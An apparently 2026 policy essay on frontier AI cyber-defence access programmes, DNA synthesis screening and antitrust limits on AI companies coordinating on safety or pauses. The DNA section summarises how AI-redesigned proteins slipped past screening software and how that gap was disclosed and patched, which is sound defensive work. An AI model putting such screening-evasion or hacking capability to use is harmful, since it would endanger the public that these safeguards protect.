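The head start was also shorter than it may have seemed. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that the newest models' hacking abilities were in line with a long trend (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He noted that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved a complex simulated attack built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute published that result on 30 April, about three weeks after Glasswing began. OpenAI restricted the version of GPT-5.5 with the fewest safeguards to vetted defenders. If it had released that version to everyone, Anthropic's partners would have lost much of their advantage. The value of early access to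 one company's model therefore depends on whether its rivals restrict theirs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a commitment to do so for the other's partners.

### Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme now includes more organisations than Glasswing and has more levels of access. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red uses specialised models for more sensitive jobs such as simulated break-ins. On 10 August OpenAI named 16 firms that would build its models into their own services (CyberScoop, *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*). They include consultancies such as Accenture and PwC and security companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

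OpenAI committed the largest sum on 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026): $1 billion for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, which it aimed to use up within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. It also began a pilot to train an initial group in checking and repairing flaws, working with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes warnings about cyberattacks to thousands of American public bodies.

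The $1 billion figure is hard to interpret because "subsidised" does not necessarily mean free, and OpenAI didn't explain whether a half-price account would count at the full price or only at the value of the discount. It reported that 2,000 organisations and workspaces already used Daybreak, but not how many flaws they had repaired. It also said that utilities serving more than half the American population had attended a meeting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out that this figure measures attendance. It doesn't show whether the utilities fixed anything.

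There are better figures for one part of Daybreak, called Patch the Planet, in which the security firm Trail of Bits helps volunteers repair open-source software. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), its engineers worked on 19 projects in the first week and found hundreds of bugs. They proposed 64 changes, and maintainers had already accepted 37. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner, but the 64 changes are public, so anyone can look them up. Many of its other findings were still confidential. Some of the 37 accepted changes add tests or new features rather than repair security flaws, and Trail of Bits considers these additions among its best contributions.

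### What financial firms told their regulator

The Glasswing and Daybreak figures come from companies with a model or a service to sell. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has no such commercial interest. In a review, it asked firms how they were using and preparing for models with hacking abilities. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) summarised the review on 2 September.

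Firms told the FCA that AI was finding flaws faster than they could deal with them. Specialists still had to decide which findings were real and which mattered, and even after they discarded many, the rest put considerable pressure on the repair teams. Several firms described the models as a stress test of their existing security. Firms testing the models thought the choice of model mattered less than the tools, controls and experts around it.

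Several firms also said that a model could combine a few minor flaws into a serious attack. A bank that repairs flaws strictly in order of severity may therefore leave those minor flaws unrepaired for months while it fixes more severe ones that are harder to exploit.

The third problem was dependence on suppliers. A bank runs a lot of software that it didn't write and can't change, so a model may help it find flaws that only the supplier can repair. Some firms had begun asking suppliers whether they could cope. This supports Anthropic's choice to start mainly with companies that make widely used software.

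The review only summarises what firms reported. The FCA gave no count of firms, flaws or repairs, and set no new rules. But firms had little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses to their regulator, so their account of the backlog is probably more reliable than a vendor's success story.

### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Anthropic, Trail of Bits and the British firms agree that repairing flaws is now the slow part. Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average.

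Suppose a volunteer who maintains a popular program gets 40 reports of serious flaws on the same day and can repair one every two weeks. After 90 days, when the finder may publish the details, the volunteer has repaired six, and anyone who reads the published reports could exploit the other 34. If each report comes with a tested repair that takes the volunteer only two days to check and install, all 40 flaws are fixed in 80 days.

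The finder can also hold some reports back, but an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws. Three security organisations judged in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

Sending repairs along with the reports looks like the best use of an AI company's money, and both companies have moved in this direction. Trail of Bits supplied the repairs itself, and also found that the AI produced far fewer false alarms when a project explained in writing what counted as a serious flaw. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software or automate the work. These credits can pay for an AI to draft repairs, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing them.

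Even a finished repair protects nobody until people install it, and neither company has published figures on how many users have done so.

### Who gets in first

Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by their reach is sensible, because one fix to a widely used product protects all its customers.

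But the most exposed organisations are often small. Meserole warned that the new models could be especially damaging for poorly funded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because they weren't worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. A repair made through Glasswing protects a rural water company only if the company installs it, and its equipment may be so old that nobody writes repairs for it any more. OpenAI's September programme suits these organisations better, although applying guarantees neither funding nor access, according to *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

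Organizations in poorer countries are even less likely to get access. OpenAI started its subsidies in the United States and intended to extend them to "partner countries" within weeks. Anthropic declined to name its 150 new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so it is hard to know whether any are in poor countries. A hospital in Malawi benefits when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows, if it has a supported copy. But software that a Malawian company wrote for the country's clinics won't get the same scrutiny unless someone there can get access to a model.

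Early access is also worth money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are partners of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A smaller security firm with equally good staff could lose customers to them because it lacks the same access. Axios also noted that selective access lets the AI companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly, at a time when both were considering a stock market listing.

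CyberScoop quoted OpenAI as saying it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but the company still decides who may use its least restricted models. It has to, because opening them to everyone would give attackers access too.

Part of the problem may have a technical solution. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code without using the model directly. They get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack. If this works, Anthropic will have less reason to keep the list of beneficiaries short. It must still make sure that customers scan only code they are responsible for, since a list of unrepaired flaws in someone else's program would be useful to an attacker.

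In October Anthropic replaced its single restricted group with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Glasswing's members moved into one of these levels, so the programme now looks more like a regulated product than a closed group. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would make the system fairer with little added burden. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work, and such a body would have no reason to favour Anthropic's customers.

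A defender chosen for a partnership also takes on a risk, because it comes to depend on a model it doesn't control. The US government order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just offered to Glasswing's members.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA by sending the sequence to a specialist supplier. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Making the DNA turns a digital design into something physical, so it is a good place to stop an attacker, whatever software produced the design.

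In 2009, long before today's AI models existed, five suppliers with about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen both orders and customers. Their founding statement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, presents the agreement as support for governments' efforts to prevent misuse. Members now commit to a common protocol that closely follows voluntary US government guidance, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

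NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, has estimated that the consortium's members hold about 80% of the market and concluded that roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. The true share may be lower, since some suppliers outside the consortium may screen too. But the estimate still points to the usual free-riding problem, because a supplier that skips screening can be cheaper and faster.

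AI added a new difficulty. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers preparing for a workshop found that screening software did not reliably recognise some dangerous proteins after AI design tools had altered them. They treated this as security researchers treat a newly found software flaw:

1. They told a small group and kept the finding confidential.
2. For ten months they worked in private with outside partners, including DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations, to measure the problem and develop repairs.
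3. They distributed the repairs to the makers and users of the screening software.
4. They published only after suppliers had widely adopted the repairs.

Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They had tested the software with four commercial suppliers. According to AEI, the repaired software missed roughly 3% of the problematic sequences.

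The researchers did this work on computers, so the 3% refers to sequences that software predicted might be dangerous, some of which would probably not work in reality. The result is better documented than most of the Glasswing and Daybreak claims because a scientific journal reviewed it and other scientists can apply to examine the data. The suppliers' checks on customers provide a second barrier when the software misses something.

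Publishing the study was risky, since the full methods could help someone get around the screening. Someone who finds a software flaw can usually publish it once most users have installed the fix, but a supplier that never updates its screening software, or never had any, stays exposed indefinitely. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, describes the compromise. The researchers sorted their data and code into levels by how dangerous each item could be, and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit. A scientist who wants access must state their identity, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews the request, and an approved user signs an agreement that can forbid passing the material on. Microsoft paid for an endowment so that the system can outlast the project, and the rules allow material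 to be released once it is no longer dangerous.

This partnership has the clearest exchange of those described here. The suppliers contributed their expertise and screening tools, and got a fix before anyone else heard about the problem. The partnership was also small, and it involved improving something the suppliers were already doing.

Reaching the suppliers that don't screen will probably take a law. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US screening practice as a series of reactive steps by government and industry after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. In 2024 the US government made screening a condition for suppliers who sell to federally funded researchers, but an executive order paused the rule in May 2025, according to the blog The Counterfactual, which adds that no country yet requires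 all suppliers to screen. In January 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules.

An open letter in June called for mandatory screening and record-keeping, and the heads of the major AI companies supported it, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). Their support is useful but costs them little, because DNA suppliers would bear nearly all the expense of the rule. AI companies could contribute more by paying for the kind of test Microsoft ran. The design tools have kept improving since 2023, so the screening software needs testing against each new generation.

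## What competition law allows rivals to agree

The DNA suppliers that promised in 2009 to screen their customers were in effect agreeing on which orders to refuse. Rivals who decide together whom to turn away usually risk breaking competition law. Nobody appears to have challenged the suppliers, and few judges would side with a customer who wanted a dangerous virus. AI companies might make some agreements that are as easy to defend, but an agreement to slow down closely resembles cartel behavior, whatever the reason for it.

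### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't break it. But courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave, even if nothing is written down.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without asking whether they did any good. The usual examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and agreeing to produce less. Courts judge nearly everything else case by case under the "rule of reason":

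1. The person suing shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing the improvement of products.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The person suing shows that the companies could have got the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

The federal appeals court that covers California adds a fourth and final step, weighing harm against benefit. In its submission *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*, the American Antitrust Institute, which favours strict enforcement, asks the authorities to recognise four steps too.

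People who sue under the rule of reason usually lose, often because they can't show harm. Much therefore depends on whether a court treats an agreement as one of the kinds it condemns outright. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their loss, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities don't want to. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that legal uncertainty alone can deter companies from cooperation that a court would probably have allowed.

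Safety is a weaker defence than most people would expect. In the 1970s an association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. AI companies would therefore have to show that an agreement improves competition, perhaps by giving customers safer products or a way to compare them. Arguing that competition is dangerous wouldn't be enough. The joint safeguard in the earlier two-firm example also reduced the public's losses, but an American court might give that benefit little weight because most of the people it protects aren't customers of either firm.

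### The European rule

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty contains a similar prohibition, which covers, for example, agreements that limit "technical development". If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the authorities don't have to prove that it had any effect. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The rule also applies to American companies whose agreements affect European customers.

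Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 has a written exemption. It is open in principle to any agreement that meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit;
- it leaves the companies competing in a substantial part of the market.

The most encouraging precedent for AI companies is an agreement among washing machine manufacturers with more than 90% of European sales to stop making or importing their least efficient models. The European Commission exempted the agreement in a decision published in 2000, estimating that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. So an industry can sometimes agree to withdraw products for the public's sake. But the manufacturers still competed to build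 better machines, and buyers got some of their money back through lower electricity bills. The Commission's 2023 guidelines also set fairly strict limits on counting benefits to people outside the market.

Those guidelines are more permissive about common standards, which rarely cause problems if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is open, access to the standard is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. A separate European rule automatically exempts many joint research projects, but rivals qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. Together, the leading AI companies would probably exceed that.

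### Protection short of an exemption

American companies can get several kinds of protection before they cooperate. Waivers, safe harbours and guidance leave companies exposed to different lawsuits, but people in the current debate often use the terms interchangeably.

| Protection | What the companies get | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines or a policy statement | An explanation of how the federal authorities judge a type of agreement | States, customers and rivals, though a court may take the guidance into account |
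| Business review letter | A statement of whether the Justice Department intends to challenge one particular plan | States, customers and rivals, and the department if it changes its mind |
| Registration of a research venture | A guarantee of case-by-case judgment, and ordinary damages instead of triple | Anyone, but for less money |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in court, if the government sponsors the agreement | Anyone, but the companies should win if they kept to its terms |
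| Exemption passed by Congress | Freedom from competition law for whatever the exemption covers | Nobody, within its limits |

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, companies can register a joint research venture by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal competition authorities, within 90 days of signing. A project to build a classifier for biological weapons could qualify, but an agreement to restrict output could not. Felstead suggests that Congress add a narrow, time-limited exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. In 2004 Congress extended the law's protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that sit on them.

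To get a business review letter, companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, which decides whether to give its view. In 2014 the department told the cybersecurity firm CyberPoint that it did not plan to challenge a platform where companies would share information about attacks. The Frontier Model Forum could request a similar letter for its exchange of jailbreaks. The request would normally become public, which might be uncomfortable for the members, but outsiders would learn more about the exchange than the Forum has told them so far.

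The Defense Production Act is the closest thing to what most people mean by an antitrust waiver. In 2020 the US government used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Congress wrote it mainly to increase supply, so it seems a poor fit for an agreement to slow AI development, but it might suit joint work on defending computer systems.

Informal approval from politicians gives companies much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that federal officials' knowledge and tacit approval did not excuse an agreement among oil companies to prop up prices. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to develop safety standards together, but the president's signature doesn't protect them if their cooperation breaks competition law.

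### Five agreements, from easy to hard

| What the companies agree | Harm a challenger would allege | Justification | Less restrictive alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| To exchange a discovered flaw | They learn one another's plans, or turn away the same customers | Every company repairs the flaw sooner | Share the flaw and the test inputs only |
| To adopt a common test | The test favours the companies that wrote it | Customers can compare models | Open the drafting to everyone and let companies use other tests too |
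| To build a safeguard together | They stop competing to build a better one | A safeguard that is cheaper, or that nobody would build alone | Leave each free to build or buy its own |
| To delay releases until a test is passed | Customers get fewer new models, and get them later | Customers don't get a dangerous product | Each company sets its own rule, and an outsider publishes the results |
| To stop training | Nobody's models improve | No company can afford to stop alone | Separate pauses, or a law |

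Sharing information about flaws is the safest of the five. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise concerns, and the 2015 cybersecurity law exempted such sharing from competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a lawyers' analysis, warns that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may share information about models' capabilities or release dates. This affects the Forum's information-sharing agreement, because "capabilities of concern" is one of the three categories it covers. A company can warn its rivals that models of a certain kind may soon be able to design a pathogen without naming its own next model or saying when it will appear.

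Even the exchange on distillation, which has an obvious security purpose, has attracted official interest. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the case in April 2026 but said his team monitors this kind of collaboration.

Courts usually allow rivals to adopt a common test under the rule of reason. Companies are most at risk if they rig the test. In the early 1980s, steel producers recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic electrical pipes. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in 1988. The bodies that write AI standards need to consider whether their standards shut out newcomers.

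Jointly building a safeguard is also defensible, especially if the companies register the project. Agreements about their own safeguards are harder to defend. Suppose five companies share a filter and each also has one of its own, as in the earlier example. A company that independently drops its own filter to save money is acting unwisely but lawfully, whereas if the five agree to drop theirs, they have agreed not to compete on safety.

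aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports an April analysis in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, which argued that Project Glasswing could breach section 1 because only its members got a powerful model. This claim looks weak as long as Anthropic chooses the members itself, since companies are mostly free to decide whom they deal with. It would be stronger if existing members could vote to keep a competitor out.

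A court would find an agreement to delay releases much harder to accept if one company's failed test also held back its rivals' products. Suppose six companies agree that any model that fails a biological test stays off the market until its developer has fixed it. A company whose models pass can still sell them straight away. If the six instead agree to all stop work on similar models when one fails, a company with a safe model has to wait because a rival's model was dangerous.

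*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. The developer of a failed model pauses and notifies the other developers, who also pause until somebody has dealt with the danger. In one variant, each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor instead of making promises directly to its rivals. Felstead considers this more defensible but not legally safe, because one company's failure still holds back another's product.

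The hypothetical biological standard described earlier could avoid the worst of these problems if a standards body published it and each company decided separately whether to follow it. The outside laboratory that tests the models would also have to keep its testing schedule secret, because anyone who knew which models it was testing could predict several companies' launches.

An agreement to stop training is the hardest to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a court could regard any joint slowdown as a deal to restrict output or innovation. Felstead thinks a formal pause agreement might well be illegal per se, citing a 1984 Supreme Court case about limits on televised college football, in which the Court described restrictions on output as "ordinarily condemned". Because a sports league can't exist unless rival teams agree on some things, the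 Court weighed the football limits before striking them down, instead of condemning them outright. AI companies might argue that a pause also can't exist without agreement, but they would be agreeing not to offer a product, while the colleges had to cooperate to offer one.

Felstead also points out that the measures that make a pause more likely to hold would be excellent evidence of an illegal agreement. The companies would commit to the pause formally, notify one another, check that everyone has stopped and penalise cheats. In the two-firm example, too, cooperation lasted only if each firm could see what the other was doing.

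Companies could try to get the same result by making public promises that depend on what rivals do, as Anthropic has. Felstead sees little risk in a pause that each company decides on independently under public pressure. But public messages to rivals can carry legal risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a complaint against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to explain how his company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. An offer to pause for safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, but a lawyer would still advise an AI company to state its own policy and leave out what it hopes others will do.

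A pause might have a slightly better chance in Europe, since Article 101 lets companies argue that an agreement is indispensable to some wider benefit. The pause would have to be short and tied to a specific danger. The officials who would judge it don't sound eager, though. The EU's competition chief argued in September that competition reduces the risk from AI, according to a Law360 headline, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

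### The argument over a waiver

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" to make a coordinated slowdown possible. Three days later, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He cited the airlines as a precedent.

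The two positions may be closer than they sound. Lehane is probably right that companies don't need a waiver to discuss flaws and tests, but they probably do need one to agree to slow down. Airlines are a good precedent for sharing warnings but not for jointly delaying products, because they don't agree to postpone one another's new routes.

On the same day as Lehane's remarks, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He thought they wanted barriers that would protect them from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, the co-founder of Cohere, which signed the Seoul commitments but doesn't belong to the Forum, objected to rules written by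 a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who by then ran its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the department was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. He said any leading AI company that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The industry had spent that week discussing its need for legal permission. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a narrow waiver for conversations.

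Former Biden administration officials didn't want an exemption either. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. This is reassuring in easy cases, but it doesn't help a company work out whether a court would consider its plan legitimate.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of competition experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help, and several suggested business review letters. One expert objected even to weighing safety against competition, which the 1978 engineers' decision arguably forbids. Another warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The panel was small, and the Chamber did not say which respondent gave which answer. Still, the panel's preference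 for guidance makes sense, because the authorities can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a statute. The main drawback is that guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits.

### Have guidelines or a waiver followed?

From 2000 to 2024 companies could consult general federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These set out how the authorities would analyse an agreement and described "safety zones" for agreements they were unlikely to challenge (DLA Piper, 2026). The authorities withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of an exemption doesn't mean he opposes guidance.

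In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. The FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed more guidance, giving information sharing and algorithmic pricing as examples. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) responded with a submission about collaboration on AI safety and security. The American Antitrust Institute wanted the authorities to drop safety zones. Another group proposed protecting research collaborations with a combined market share of up to 25%, according to aicentral, though that limit would probably exclude the companies whose cooperation matters most.

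By early December 2026 there was no public sign of new guidelines, a waiver or a business review letter for AI safety. The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but it is about how prosecutors assess a company's own compliance programme, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have made a narrower proposal, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the annual defence bill now included the proposal. Gold (2026) was more cautious in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, and it is unclear whether the final bill will contain it. If the proposal doesn't pass by early January,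 the senators will have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses there, according to the election results in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The exemption would protect the kind of information sharing the Forum already runs, but not a joint slowdown.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first legal test may come from customers. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies that day, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,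 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The claim looks weak on the public evidence. The chief executives' replies differed, and the only specific promise among them was not about slowing down. But Lehane's statement that the companies had been working together for weeks gives the subscribers a good reason to ask for internal documents, which could look better or worse than the essay.

The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals had held back innovation in search engines. The judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available. It may be just as hard to prove what a chatbot would otherwise have been able to do by now. The companies may therefore win, but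 the case could still take years. A promise from the federal authorities not to sue would only partly reassure them, because subscribers could still sue.

### The carmakers who shared their patents

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had worked together on pollution controls since the early 1950s, when scientists were linking cars to the smog in Los Angeles, and in 1955 they agreed to share the resulting patents free of charge. To outsiders, this must have looked like responsible cooperation.

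The department alleged that the arrangement was a conspiracy to go slowly. Since every company would get every invention, none could gain an advantage by being first, and the companies had allegedly agreed that none would fit or publicise a device before the others were ready. In 1961, according to the complaint, they delayed a simple device that recycled engine fumes, although they could have fitted it to cars nationwide a year earlier and at least some were willing to.

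In the best-known episode, the carmakers told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. In the summer of 1964, the state approved four devices from independent makers, which meant that new cars would need controls a year earlier. The carmakers then announced that they could equip their 1966 models after all.

The carmakers settled the case in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything or paying a fine, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their patents free to anyone who asked. For ten years, they also couldn't submit joint statements on emission standards to regulators unless a regulator invited them to.

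Sharing patents made each device cheaper to adopt, and lower cost is also the main argument for sharing AI safeguards. But sharing may also have removed the best reason to invent a device. Companies can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what they will share and competing on everything else. They can also let independent suppliers sell rival safeguards, as the four device makers did in California.

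### The carmakers who agreed on a tank

The facts of the European case are better established because the companies admitted them. Diesel cars can remove much of the harmful nitrogen oxide from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Injecting more of it cleans the exhaust better but empties the tank sooner, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

For about five years from 2009, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss technology that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid into it. They agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and on how much fluid a car would typically use. In July 2021 the European Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million between them. Daimler paid nothing because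 it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

The Commission also told the companies that it had no concerns about them standardising the opening where drivers pour in the fluid, discussing the fluid's quality or jointly developing software for dosing it. They broke the law by removing one another's uncertainty about how clean their cars would be.

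AI companies could easily cross the same line without anyone suggesting a cartel. For example, engineers from several companies might meet to discuss a shared biological filter. One says his company plans to run it on every tenth conversation to save computing power, and the others say that sounds about right. Each company still meets its legal duties and nobody has mentioned a price, but each engineer now knows that the other companies won't check a larger share of conversations.

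### Precautions

The five cases and the two carmaker disputes suggest some practical rules for companies that want to work together on safety:

- Write down one problem the group will work on, and stop when it is solved. The American carmakers' joint programme ran for more than a decade and, by the department's account, came to govern when each company would act.
- Let a neutral third party collect anything sensitive and send back only what members need. A laboratory can tell each company how its own model did without revealing the others' scores or schedules.
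- Have a competition lawyer approve the agenda, attend the meetings and stop any discussion that strays. An engineer who is talking about tank sizes may not notice that he is also fixing how clean the cars will be.
- Keep prices, customers, training budgets and release plans out of the room.
- State in the agreement that every member may exceed the common level, act sooner or leave. Then make sure that members' private conversations don't tell a different story.

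Using a neutral third party protects companies less than many people assume. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had fed private data on their rooms into the same pricing software. The hotels allegedly knew their rivals were doing the same and mostly followed the software's recommendations. The court held that this could amount to an agreement. Another appeals court had ruled the other way in a similar case from Las Vegas, according to Legal 500. An AI auditor that tells several companies when to stop would be in a position comparable to that of the pricing software, although the reason for coordinating would be much better.

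These rules also have a drawback, because engineers who may not discuss release plans can't warn a rival that its next model will appear before a shared repair is ready. A company could address this by sending the warning earlier to everyone, including companies with no launch planned.

None of the precautions would make a joint pause legally safe, because the restriction is the whole purpose of the agreement. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a defined threshold, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. American companies can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that rivals may jointly ask the government for rules, even ones that would reduce competition.

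## Industry bodies with power over their members

Congress has not passed a law requiring every developer to stop at a defined threshold. Companies that don't want to wait for one can create an industry body and give it power over its members. Many organisations that call themselves industry bodies have no such power, so it helps to ask what a particular body could do to a member that breaks a promise.

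### Five powers

| | Admitting members | Setting rules | Inspecting | Punishing | Can the government overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Chooses its members | Recommends | No | Can expel a member at most | No |
| Standards body | Usually lets anyone affected take part | Writes rules that companies may adopt or ignore | Usually leaves this to separate certifiers | A certifier can withdraw a certificate | Not directly, but a regulator can ignore the standard or make it law |
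| Self-regulatory body | Covers most or all of an industry | Binds its members | Yes | Fines, suspends or expels | In the strongest versions, yes |
| Regulator | Has no members, since a law decides whom it covers | Binds every company the law covers | Yes | Fines companies or stops their sales | It is part of the government, but courts and legislatures can overrule it |

The limit on the body described in the last column tends to strengthen the powers in the other four columns, because legislatures are reluctant to make companies obey a private organisation that nobody supervises.

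The Frontier Model Forum belongs in the first row. It chooses its members and recommends practices, but the three mandates it lists include neither inspection nor punishment. Its information-sharing agreement goes a little further, because members accept limits on how they use what they learn.

A new New York state office will enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 against frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These developers must register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so even a state regulator may have little power to punish it.

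An industry body has a different problem because its members can leave. Suppose a company releases a model without running a test that its industry body requires, and the body fines it $50 million. If customers don't care about membership, the company can resign instead of paying and lose nothing, so the fine won't deter it. But the company will pay if it has to be a member to sell its models.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

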